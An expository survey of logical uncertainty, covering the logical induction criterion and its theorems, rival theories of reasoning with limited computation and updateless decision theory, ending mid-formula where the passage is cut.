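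A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is a logical inductor.

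This criterion is much weaker than the classical demand, which forbids any guaranteed loss, however small or hard to find. It permits a woman to lose the 39 cents she pays to bet against a correct multiplication, but not to keep mispricing multiplications forever in a way that an efficient program could profit from. This deals with Eells's objection that a bookmaker only has to know one theorem the reasoner lacks. A trader may have particular theorems written into its code, but the reasoner may lose to it for a while, as long as the reasoner eventually corrects the prices.

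The criterion is stricter in one respect than the classical requirement that no Dutch book be possible. A Dutch book has to make a profit in every possible world, but a trader can exploit a market even if its gains are unlimited in only some plausible worlds, provided its losses are limited in all of them.

### An overpriced digit of pi

Consider claims of the form "digit n of pi is a 7", where n is so large that no trader can calculate the digit before it has to trade. (An efficient trader can calculate the nth digit on day n, so Garrabrant and colleagues choose the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast.) Suppose that 10% of these claims are true, that no efficient method can pick out a group of them with a different share of truths, and that the market keeps pricing each new claim at 15 cents.

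A trader can sell one share in each claim for 15 cents. It has to pay out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains 5 cents per bet on average. Its profit keeps growing, reaching about $50 after 1,000 bets and about $500 after 10,000.

The trader's possible losses must also be limited. If it sold a share every day while the digits took centuries to calculate, there would always be a plausible world in which all the open claims were true, and its possible losses would grow without limit. It should therefore sell one share and wait for the deductive process to settle that digit before selling another, so that it never has more than 85 cents at risk on an open bet. An early run of 7s could put it behind, but only by a finite amount, because 10% of the digits are 7s in the long run. Waiting doesn't stop the trader from exploiting the market, since the definition of exploitation sets no deadline.

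A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing these claims at 15 cents. It can't keep returning to 15 cents either, because the trader can skip the days when the price is right. To satisfy the continuity rule, the trader can sell nothing at 11 cents or below, a full share at 12 cents or above, and a fraction in between. Other traders can use thresholds closer to 10 cents. Still others can buy whenever the price is too low. In the long run, 10 cents is the only price that none of them can exploit.

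### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can set prices that no efficient trader can exploit. The program combines all the traders into a single trader and chooses prices at which this combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

The first step is to list the efficient traders. No program can determine in general whether another program is efficient, but a program can enforce a time limit on another. The list pairs every possible program with every time limit of a suitable form, such as n^k + k steps on day n, and the algorithm cancels a program's trades if it runs over its limit. Every efficient trader appears on this list. The algorithm starts with a few traders and adds more each day.

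Many of these traders would lose unlimited amounts, so the second step gives each one a budget. A subroutine called Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than b dollars. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* emphasises that the trader must be able to afford an order in every propositionally consistent world not yet ruled out. Winnings add to the budget, so successful traders can place larger orders. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a clever trader will need, so the algorithm includes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.

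The third step adds up all the orders, with a weight of 2^(−k−b) on the copy of the kth trader that has a budget of b dollars. These weights limit the total possible loss to $2, because the weighted budgets of the first trader's copies add up to $1, those of the second trader's to 50 cents, those of the third's to 25 cents, and so on. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do so. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and could lose at most $2 on the rest, so it would exploit the market too. The algorithm therefore only has to stop the combined trader from exploiting the market.

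The last step finds the prices. Suppose first that there is only one sentence. At price p the combined trader orders T(p) shares, where a negative number means selling. Consider the rule that moves the price from p to p + T(p), cutting it off at 0 or 1 if it goes past either end. The rule is continuous and takes every price between 0 and 1 to another price between 0 and 1, so at least one price stays where it is. At that price one of three things is true:

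- The trader orders nothing.
- The price is $1 and the trader wants to buy, so it pays a dollar for something worth at most a dollar.
- The price is 0 and the trader wants to sell, so it gives shares away for nothing.

The trader can't gain in any of these cases, whether or not the sentence is true. For example, if the trader orders 10 × (0.4 − p) shares at price p, the price settles at 40 cents, and the trader orders nothing.

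With many sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, which *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls a quirk of the design. The possible price lists form a cube with one dimension for each sentence. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that maps such a cube into itself leaves some point unmoved, so the same argument works for many sentences.

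The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the program tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain no more than 1/2^n dollars on day n in any world. Its total gain over all time is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, or $1. Since exploitation requires unlimited gains, the combined trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader. The construction works for any deductive process.

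### Convergence and coherence

The theorems that follow assume that a program can list the theory's axioms, that the theory is consistent, and that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict the theory. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market without the property being proved.

The first theorem is that the price of every sentence converges. If a sentence's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and gain at least 20 cents each time. The theorem holds for any deductive process, so a troll who uses a program to choose true theorems and publish them in a misleading order can't stop the price from converging.

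The limiting prices, written P_∞, are also coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the deductive process to output the theorem and then buy a share every day, gaining about 5 cents each time. If A and B provably excluded each other but the price of "A or B" settled above the sum of their separate prices, a trader could sell "A or B" and buy both A and B. The payoffs would cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader would keep the price difference.

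Demski's earlier approximation was also coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say logical induction's main appeal is that its prices become reasonable much sooner.

### Learning patterns before the proofs

Like an inductively coherent program, a logical inductor learns any quickly computable sequence of theorems. The probability it assigns to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs take to find. For a quickly computable sequence of refutable sentences, the probability tends to 0.

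Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run as its input grows. There may be no proof that it does this for every input, but running it on any particular input proves it for that input. For large enough n, any logical inductor assigns a probability near 1 to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, perhaps centuries before the run would finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

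Judging the nth sentence on the nth day is arbitrary but makes little difference. The even-numbered and odd-numbered theorems each form a quickly computable sequence, so the result applies to both, and the prices eventually become accurate at a rate of at least two theorems per day. The same argument works for faster schedules, such as one that reaches theorem n² on day n.

The prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences. Suppose a program can quickly list an endless series of groups of seven claims, where exactly three claims in each group are true but it is hard to tell which. The seven prices in the nth group will then add up to nearly 3 by day n. The general theorem covers any linear inequality that holds between the truth values, such as one claim being at least as likely as another that implies it. Together with coherence in the limit, this theorem implies all three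 conditions of inductive coherence.

Halting is harder, because a theory can't always prove that a program runs forever. If the programs in a quickly computable sequence all run forever but the theory can't prove it, a logical inductor never becomes certain that any of them runs forever. But it does stop expecting them to halt soon. For any computable function f, no matter how fast it grows, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0.

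### Frequencies and calibration

The example about pi illustrates a general theorem about quickly computable sequences of sentences, each of which the theory can prove or refute. Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, in the long run, a fraction p of the sentences are true, both in the whole sequence and in any infinite selection that an efficient method can make from it. The method may use the market's prices, as long as its selections depend on them continuously. If the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

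Logical induction solves both halves of the problem with the same prices, including the half that inductive coherence could not solve. If the digits of pi are pseudorandom, a claim that a distant digit is a 7 ends up with a probability of about 10%, and so does a complicated claim that is provably equivalent to it, even if nobody has written out the proof connecting them.

Logical inductors are also calibrated under some conditions. Given a quickly computable sequence of provable or refutable sentences, one for each day, an inductor may assign that day's sentence a probability between 75% and 85% on infinitely many days. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between 75% and 85%.

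The share of true sentences may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sequence that comes in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster says that the same unpredictable digit of pi is even. As with the growing batches of questions that share a hidden coin, the latest cluster dominates the average, so a forecaster who rightly said 50% every time would look badly calibrated on most days. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the share will come arbitrarily close to the right range again and again. A stronger version of the frequency theorem uses the sparse selections that the MIRI researchers had developed for delayed feedback, and it still gives each sentence a probability of 50%.

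### Doubt about what nobody has proved

In the limit, a logical inductor gives probability 1 only to sentences the theory proves, and 0 only to sentences it refutes. Suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence tended to 0. A trader with $1 could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than $1 but would collect an unlimited number of shares. Since the theory never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth a dollar. The criterion counts this as exploiting the market, even if the trader never collects any money.

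For any unrefuted sentence A, P_∞(A) has a lower bound of C × 2^(−k), where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints A, and C is a positive constant, the same for every sentence. This bound is higher for simpler sentences. A logical inductor also gives positive probability to a whole consistent theory with infinitely many axioms, if a program can list them. The usual axioms of set theory are an example, if they are consistent.

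If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, a logical inductor will never become certain of it, however many cases it checks. Sawin and Demski's result showed that a computable reasoner has to give up something here, and Garrabrant and colleagues gave up confirmation of universal claims. Similarly, the probability the inductor assigns to the consistency of Peano arithmetic stays strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable f, the probability it assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1.

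The usual formula for conditional probability, the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, gives a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom. Early on, though, the market may price "A and B" higher than B. If the prices are 12 cents and 1 cent, the division gives a probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps the result at 100%.

Other theorems deal with a logical inductor's beliefs about its own present and future prices, which matter for agents that have to trust their successors. One theorem covers self-referential sentences. If a sequence contains, for each day n, a sentence stating that its own price on day n is below 80 cents, the prices tend to 80 cents. They come so close that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it.

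### No guarantee for any particular day

All of these results concern what happens eventually. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23, and one could do the same for the first billion days. The criterion therefore does not restrict a reasoner's beliefs on any given day.

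There is no general method for finding the day after which a sentence's price stays within a given margin of its limit. If a program could find that day for every sentence and every margin, one could use it to calculate the limiting prices to any accuracy. For Peano arithmetic those prices are coherent, and no program can calculate a coherent assignment. The theorems about the nth sentence on the nth day don't provide a starting date either. They guarantee that for any margin of error there is some day after which the prices are close enough, but they put no limit on how late that day may be.

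Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, make a strong case that this kind of guarantee is worth little. They study coherent probabilities over arithmetic in general and don't discuss logical induction. They prove that a program's estimates can converge to such probabilities, but that no program's estimates can always approach them from below, which would at least give a lower bound on each probability. After any amount of computation, the estimate may be far from the limit, and nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about very large samples, but they usually have some idea of how quickly their estimates improve. Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings, a probability that can be computed only in the limit is as useless as one that arithmetic can't define.

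The objection applies directly to P_∞, which is a coherent assignment of this kind. It is less decisive against logical induction as a whole, since many of the theorems describe how the daily prices relate to one another long before they reach their limits. But someone who wants to act on today's prices still cannot know whether they are good yet.

### The cost of computing the prices

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it must search for prices that work in every relevant world, and 100 sentences can be true or false in more than 10^30 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty". They add that it uses its resources inefficiently and has no way of deciding which questions are worth thinking about, so it does not meet Savage's request for a theory that accounts for the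 time and effort that thinking takes.

A better search method would help only up to a point, because a logical inductor always needs more computing power than the traders it withstands. Suppose an efficient program could calculate a market's prices for day n. A trader could run it to find the price of the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", and therefore whether the sentence was true. It could then buy one share if the sentence was true or sell one if it was false, gaining at least 50 cents. The continuity rule would not prevent this, because the trader could place a fixed order instead of reacting to the price. By repeating this each time the previous bet was settled, it would exploit the market. No logical inductor can therefore be efficient in the sense that its traders are. A market that considers only faster traders, such as those taking at most about n²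 steps, can run on less computing power, but it will miss patterns that slower traders would have found.

### Track records and reasons

A logical inductor gives a distant digit of pi a 10% chance of being a 7 because traders who bet at other odds lost money. The algorithm doesn't need to find a reason why the digits should be evenly spread. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the way the prices change is "not very transparent", and that there may be a more principled account of how a reasoner should revise particular probabilities.

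*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes logical induction as inductive, since it puts more weight on algorithms that have done well so far. The paper instead aims for a deductive method, which would estimate a quantity from heuristic arguments about it. A heuristic argument supports an estimate without proving it. For example, one can estimate how many twin primes lie below some large number by treating the primes as if they were scattered at random with the right density. Such an argument could support a probability for a claim that has no obvious track record. According to the paper, though, few people have tried to formalise this kind of estimation, so it is not yet a finished alternative to logical induction.

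Logical induction remains a reference point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to open problems for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Its example is an agent that can read another agent's program and wants to know whether that agent will cooperate. If the first agent relies on proof alone, it either finds a proof within its time limit or learns nothing. A logical inductor would assign a probability to "the other agent cooperates" and revise it as more theorems were proved. But an agent that has to act tomorrow would be relying on a single day's probability, and the logical induction criterion does not guarantee that this probability is reliable.

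## Other theories of belief under limited reasoning

Logical induction gives every sentence a probability but guarantees nothing about any particular day. Other theories give up different parts of the standard picture, and they can be compared on the earlier question of whether a number N near 10^100 is prime. Before anyone tries to divide N, the sensible estimate is 1 in 230. If someone then divides N by each of the 168 primes below 1,000 and finds no factor, the estimate should rise to about 1 in 19, because only about 8% of numbers pass that test and every prime of this size does. Coherence rules out both estimates because it requires the probability that N is prime to be 0 or 1.

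### Coherence with what a person has worked out

Hacking's 1967 proposal keeps the betting argument but counts only the worlds a person has not ruled out. Pettigrew turns this into an exact rule called Personal Probabilism. Each remaining world is represented by a list that assigns 1 to every claim true in that world and 0 to every false one. The person's credences obey the rule if they are a weighted average of these lists. By a theorem of de Finetti's, these are exactly the credences that no set of bets can turn into a loss in every remaining world.

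Pettigrew illustrates the rule with three sentences, A, B and "A or B". For example, A could be "N is prime" and B could be "N has a prime factor below 1,000". As a person works out how the sentences are related, their credences must obey more of the ordinary laws of probability. Someone who hasn't noticed how the third sentence is built has eight possible worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and may give the sentences any credences, even a lower one to "A or B" than to A. Noticing the "or" rules out four worlds, so the credence in "A or B" must be at least as high as each of the other two and no higher than their sum. Realising that N can't be prime and also have a small factor rules out one more world, so the credence in "A or B" must equal the sum.

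The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worries that a rule like this constrains no one, since any claim might seem possibly false to somebody. Pettigrew replies that although no claim has to be certain for everyone, each person must still be certain of some claims. For example, someone who has found that 7 divides N has ruled out every world in which N is prime. If a lapse leaves them 50% confident that N is prime, they have broken the rule.

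Critics usually object that the rule is too weak. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argues that tying coherence to a person's state of knowledge leaves little of the mathematical structure of probability and makes the theory depend on the disputed notion of knowledge. Pettigrew's version avoids the second problem because it depends only on which worlds a person's thinking has eliminated, whether or not the result counts as knowledge. The first problem remains, since the rule allows probabilities of 1 in 230, 50% and 99% before the person does any work on N.

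It also doesn't always determine how to revise these numbers. If the person already gave 8% to "N has no prime factor below 1,000", they can apply Bayes' theorem when the divisions are finished and move from 1 in 230 to 1 in 19. Pettigrew points out that if they had never considered that sentence, the divisions would still eliminate worlds, but the person would have no earlier credence in it to put into the formula.

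### Learning that one thing implies another

Garber's proposal was a response to a puzzle that Clark Glymour had raised in the philosophy of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If physicists were already certain of the drift, conditioning on it could not make the theory any more probable. Garber's answer is that Einstein instead learned that the theory implied the drift. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as they thought of the theory.

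To allow for this kind of learning, Garber gives up on a single language for all of science. A scientist working on a particular problem needs only the sentences relevant to it, and Garber compares the result to a hand-held calculator rather than a robot scientist. He treats a sentence such as "A implies B" as a single unit with no internal structure. Coherence then requires certainty about truths that depend only on "and", "or" and "not", but it places no limit on the probability of "A implies B".

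One further rule gives "implies" some of its meaning. A reasoner who is certain of both A and "A implies B" must be certain of B. Stated for all probabilities, the rule is

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

Garber proves that a reasoner can obey this rule and still be unsure of almost every implication. He also proves that learning an implication can support a theory even if the evidence is already known. In his numerical example, the evidence is certain, the theory and the implication each have probability 40%, and both hold with probability 30%. Learning the implication raises the theory's probability to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. With other starting numbers, the theory's probability could fall instead. It rises only if the scientist thought the implication was more likely to hold if the theory was true, and Garber admits that he could find no illuminating account of when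 that is reasonable.

In the case of N, the reasoner learns that arithmetic implies that N has no prime factor below 1,000. If the reasoner initially gives this a probability of 8% and gives N a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, conditioning raises the chance that N is prime to 1 in 19. Garber's theory therefore explains the change from the first estimate to the second, but its rules don't favour these starting probabilities over others.

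The best-known objection concerns the word "implies". Van Fraassen (1988) points out in *The problem of old evidence* that "A and B" also obeys Garber's rule, so the rule does not ensure that the scientist has learned an implication. The natural remedy is to add a rule in the other direction: if B holds whenever A does, in every state of opinion the scientist could reach by learning more, then the scientist must be certain that A implies B. But a physicist who is certain of Mercury's drift will remain certain of it after any further conditioning, so in every state the physicist could reach, the drift holds whenever Einstein's theory does. The physicist must therefore be certain of the implication before doing the calculation, and again has nothing to learn. More generally, van Fraassen proves that under both rules "A implies B" always has the same probability as "A is false or B is true".

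This is a serious problem for Garber's account of Einstein, but a smaller one for arithmetic. For someone who is certain of the axioms, van Fraassen's result makes "the axioms imply that N is prime" exactly as probable as "N is prime". The two should be equally probable, because the axioms settle whether N is prime, and the person can still give each sentence a probability of 1 in 230.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Garber's approach can be repaired. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that the approach can't solve the problem of old evidence even in principle, and that classical Bayesian methods do solve it. Howson applies this criticism to a 2015 version by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson as well, which no longer assumes that the evidence is certain.

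Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a person's state of mind with multiple sets of credences rather than a single one. Each set governs a different kind of choice. As the person's attention shifts, further batches of obvious logical facts become available. Someone might therefore know that 3 divides N when asked about N's digits, but fail to use this when asked whether N is prime.

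### The best efficient guess on average

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) treats uncertainty about a calculation as a problem of approximation. Computer scientists usually use that term for algorithms that find a nearly optimal solution, such as a delivery route close to the shortest. Kosoy extends the idea to yes-or-no questions. The theory makes the idealised assumption that the questions come from a known probability distribution, and it limits the reasoner to efficient computation.

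An estimator receives a yes-or-no question and returns a number. Its error is the square of the difference between that number and the truth, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The estimator is optimal if no other efficient estimator has a noticeably lower average error as the questions get longer. Because the error is squared, the average is lowest when the estimator returns the probability that the answer is yes. If 1 number in 230 is prime and an estimator cannot tell which ones are, the best it can do by always answering with the same number is to answer 1/230.

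Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist under certain conditions and that they behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities. For example, adding the optimal estimates of two quantities gives an optimal estimate of their sum. This is because an optimal estimator makes no average error that an efficient test can find. If its estimates were too low on average for some group of questions that an efficient test could pick out, another estimator could use the test, raise the estimates slightly for that group, and be more accurate. When the estimates of two quantities have no such error, neither does their sum.

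In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found an algorithm that determines whether any number is prime, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number's length. A rival estimator can run this algorithm and make no errors, so an optimal estimator must give almost every large number a value close to 0 or 1. The estimate of 1 in 230 for N is reasonable for a person working by hand, but it is poor by this standard because a computer can test N in less than a second.

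An efficient reasoner might be unsure of the answer to a harder question, such as whether the smaller of two large primes of similar length ends in a 7, given only their product. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor such a product. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so if no efficient method does better than guessing, the optimal estimate is about 25%. The same approach could apply to proofs. One could estimate the chance that a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, estimate the same chance for its negation, and divide the first estimate by the sum of the two.

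The guarantee holds on average across questions, so it is less useful to someone who cares about one particular question. It also depends on where the questions come from. If the products came from software that tends to generate small factors ending in 7, 25% would be too low. Someone given a single number has to decide which distribution it came from, which is the old problem of deciding which claims are similar.

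### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless they see a connection. In 1971, for example, Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam made a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu want exact rules for this kind of reasoning. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the safety of AI systems. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the principle in essentially the same form in 2012. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Tao used it to explain why the ABC conjecture in number theory ought to be true.

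The question about N shows how this works. A number is prime if no prime up to its square root divides it, which for N means primes up to about 10^50. Half of all numbers are not divisible by 2, two thirds are not divisible by 3, and four fifths are not divisible by 5. If these facts are unrelated, the chance that N escapes every prime up to 10^50 is

1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 × ...

and so on, which comes to about 1 in 205.

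This is about 12% too high. The assumption that divisibility by one prime is unrelated to divisibility by another holds for 3 and 5 but fails for very large primes. N can't be divisible by three different primes near 10^40, because their product would be far larger than N. An estimator that was also given the prime number theorem would correct the answer to 1 in 230. After the 168 divisions, it would drop the factors for primes below 1,000 and arrive at 1 in 19.

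A single further argument can change the estimate completely. The presumption of independence gives N and N + 1 a chance of about 1 in 53,000 of both being prime, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the chance is actually 0. For N and N + 2, considering parity raises the estimate, because if one is odd then so is the other.

Christiano and colleagues are looking for an algorithm they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a collection of arguments, and return an estimate that later arguments could overturn. They distinguish this from experiment. For example, one could estimate the density of primes by testing a few thousand random numbers of the right size, but the result would not depend on any reason why primes have that density.

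No such estimator exists yet. Christiano and colleagues propose conditions that one should meet, and show that a simple way of formalising the presumption of independence is inadequate. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones. Even true arguments can mislead if someone selects them to favour a conclusion. A person who wanted N to look prime could report that 7, 11 and 13 don't divide it and leave out that 3 does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes the arguments as an input, so someone or something has to choose them.

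The 2024 paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proposes a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Suppose an estimator is told that N is odd and puts the chance that N is prime at 1 in 115. It will next be told whether 3 divides N. There is a one in three chance that it does, which would reduce the estimate to 0, and a two in three chance that it doesn't, which would raise the estimate to about 1 in 77. Weighted by these chances, the new estimates should average 1 in 115, the same as the original estimate, and they do. If the average were higher, the original estimate would be predictably too low.

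It is hard to check whether a given estimator meets this condition for every argument. The paper therefore also considers a weaker goal, roughly that errors average to zero over some distribution of problems, but finds obstacles to that too in two test cases. Still, this is the only approach here meant to derive 1 in 230 from reasons specific to N and its size.

### Judging choices instead of beliefs

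In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) ask what a limited agent should do without first asking what it should believe, much as a gambler can do well without being able to state the odds. The agent faces an endless series of choices, each followed by a reward. A hypothesis, in their sense, consists of recommended choices and promised rewards. Roughly, the agent is rational if it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that deliver the high rewards promised.

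Suppose that in each round the agent can take either one cent or a ticket that pays $1 if a new number near 10^100 is prime. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of two cents a round. The ticket earns less than half a cent on average, so the prediction is too high and the agent stops following the hypothesis. A second hypothesis always recommends the cent and accurately predicts a reward of one cent. A third tests each number with a fast algorithm, recommends the ticket only when the number is prime, and predicts $1 in those rounds and one cent in the others. Its predictions are also accurate, and the rewards are higher, so the agent should come to follow it. The agent never needs a probability that any number is prime.

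The agent has to keep testing hypotheses because a good one may do badly by chance early on. It can leave longer and longer gaps between tests. For example, it could test a hypothesis in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which gives infinitely many tests but takes up a shrinking share of the rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues also want to avoid the contradictions that arise when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent itself, as happens in any game where the other players try to predict the agent. They prove a "folk theorem" about which strategies their agents can settle into when playing against one another. In game theory, folk theorems typically show that repeated play can sustain many different outcomes, including cooperation.

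However, the theory offers little help with a choice that comes only once. The agent learns which promises to believe by seeing many of them kept or broken, and after any finite number of rounds it may still be following a bad hypothesis. The theory therefore gives no guarantee to a mathematician deciding whether to spend ten years on one conjecture.

### Where the theories differ

The table sets the five theories beside logical induction. Its third column gives each theory's answer to the question about N.

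| Theory | What it gives up | Is N prime? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Certainty about theorems the person has not worked out | Any probability, until the person finds a factor or a proof | Which probability to start from |
| Garber | Certainty about what implies what | Any starting probability, revised by Bayes' theorem | Which probability to start from, and what "implies" means |
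| Kosoy | Unlimited computing power | Close to 0 or 1 for almost all large numbers | Whether the estimate is good for this particular number |
| Christiano and colleagues | The demand for proof | 1 in 205, then 1 in 230, then 1 in 19 as arguments arrive | Whether a sound estimator exists |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Probabilities for individual claims | Whichever bet has kept its promises | What to do in a choice that comes only once |
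| Logical induction | Coherence on any given day | Close to 0 or 1 eventually, for a sequence of numbers | How long "eventually" is |

The entry for logical induction follows from what Garrabrant and colleagues prove about quickly computable sequences of theorems. If a program can quickly print a list of numbers, another program can test each number and print the true statement, either "this number is prime" or "this number is not prime". These statements form such a sequence.

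The firmest results in these theories hold in the long run or on average. Kosoy's estimator has to perform well across a distribution of questions, and both the logical inductor and the agent of Oesterheld and colleagues need unlimited feedback. Heuristic arguments are meant to assess a single claim of current interest, but nobody has found rules for them that are known to work. Hacking's and Garber's theories can be applied to a single claim now, but they permit nearly any answer.

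Someone building a reasoning system would also want to know how much computation a given question requires. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors gives no useful estimates of this, and no upper limits on what a reasoner can achieve with a fixed amount of computation. It recommends improving the theory in both respects. Researchers could then skip any machine learning experiment whose result the improved theory already predicted. *ARCHES* adds that such a theory could also inspire new and more efficient learning algorithms.

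## Agents that treat their own decisions as logical facts

An agent that has read its own program can still be unsure what it will do next, just as a programmer can be unsure what code will do before anyone has run it. If the agent is deterministic, its program and inputs determine its choice, so "this program outputs 1 on this input" is a claim that arithmetic proves or refutes. To find out which, the agent has to carry out the computation rather than observe the world, and carrying out the computation is how it decides.

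A logically omniscient agent would know its choice before it began to deliberate, so it couldn't compare its options in the usual way, by asking what will probably happen given that it takes action A. If the agent is certain that it won't take A, the formula for conditional probability divides 0 by 0, as Demski and Garrabrant note. An agent that isn't omniscient has this problem less often, but it may still work out what it is going to do.

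### One computation, several events

In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, two robots in separate rooms run the same program and have the same memories. Each can press a button that pays itself $1 or a button that pays the other robot $10. The same computation on the same input can't give two different results, so either both robots get $10 or both get $1. A robot that takes this into account presses the $10 button. A robot that instead treated the other's choice as already settled would prefer the $1 button, because it adds a dollar whatever the other robot does.

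A predictor that has read the agent's code creates the same situation. In Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already run the agent's program and put the million in the opaque box only if the program chose that box alone, so an agent that takes both leaves with $1,000. Because the predictor and the agent run the same program, one logical fact about its output determines both the contents of the opaque box and the agent's choice.

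Many philosophers think that the agent should take both boxes anyway, because nothing it does now can change what is in them. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends this even when both boxes are transparent. Taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Schwarz grants that almost all the people who take one box end up with a million, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000. He is criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent does. They disagree about what makes a choice rational, and a better theory of logical uncertainty would not settle that. Such a theory would help those who side with Yudkowsky and Soares to say what an agent should do when the predictor's program merely resembles its own.

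### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) turned the idea into a general procedure, later named updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai, who came to worry about publishing it, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision program, S. S has access to its own source code and to a string X that records all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output Y.

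If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y. S's output also determines the output of some programs that never call S, such as one that always gives the same output as S or always gives the first bit of S's output. Wei Dai treats the physical universe as another program, with S running somewhere inside it.

S comes with a list of programs that it cares about and a utility function U, which scores each way that those programs might run. Call one such way E. For each possible output Y, a "mathematical intuition" module gives E a probability P_Y(E). S then returns the Y with the largest value of

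sum over all E of P_Y(E) × U(E).

Wei Dai did not specify how this module works. He called handling logical uncertainty an open problem and described the rule of maximising expected utility under such uncertainty as a temporary placeholder.

The module's role is clearest in counterfactual mugging, a bet that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Wei Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses keeps its $100 either way, so paying is worth $4,950 more on average.

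Paying costs $50 on average, because the agent pays only half the time. It is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. The predictor's program and the agent's program are both fixed, so whether paying raises that chance is a question about logic. This question is harder than the one in *Math for AI safety*, where an agent needs the probability that another program will cooperate. UDT needs a probability for what the predictor's program would output if S returned Y, for every Y, including the outputs that S will not return.

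S is called "updateless" because it never revises its probabilities after seeing X. It still reproduces the effects of ordinary learning where they are useful. Suppose an urn holds five red and five white balls, and S must state a probability of red before each draw, with a score that rewards accuracy. The responses that score best across all possible orders of drawing start at 5/10, then go to 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same values Bayes' theorem gives.

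Choosing one response at a time has a flaw. Suppose two copies of an agent, one told "1" and the other told "2", win a prize only if one answers A and the other answers B. Neither copy has a reason to prefer A or B on its own. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a revised version in which the agent chooses a whole table f of responses, one for every input it might receive. It computes

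EU(f) = sum over all E of M(f, E) × U(E),

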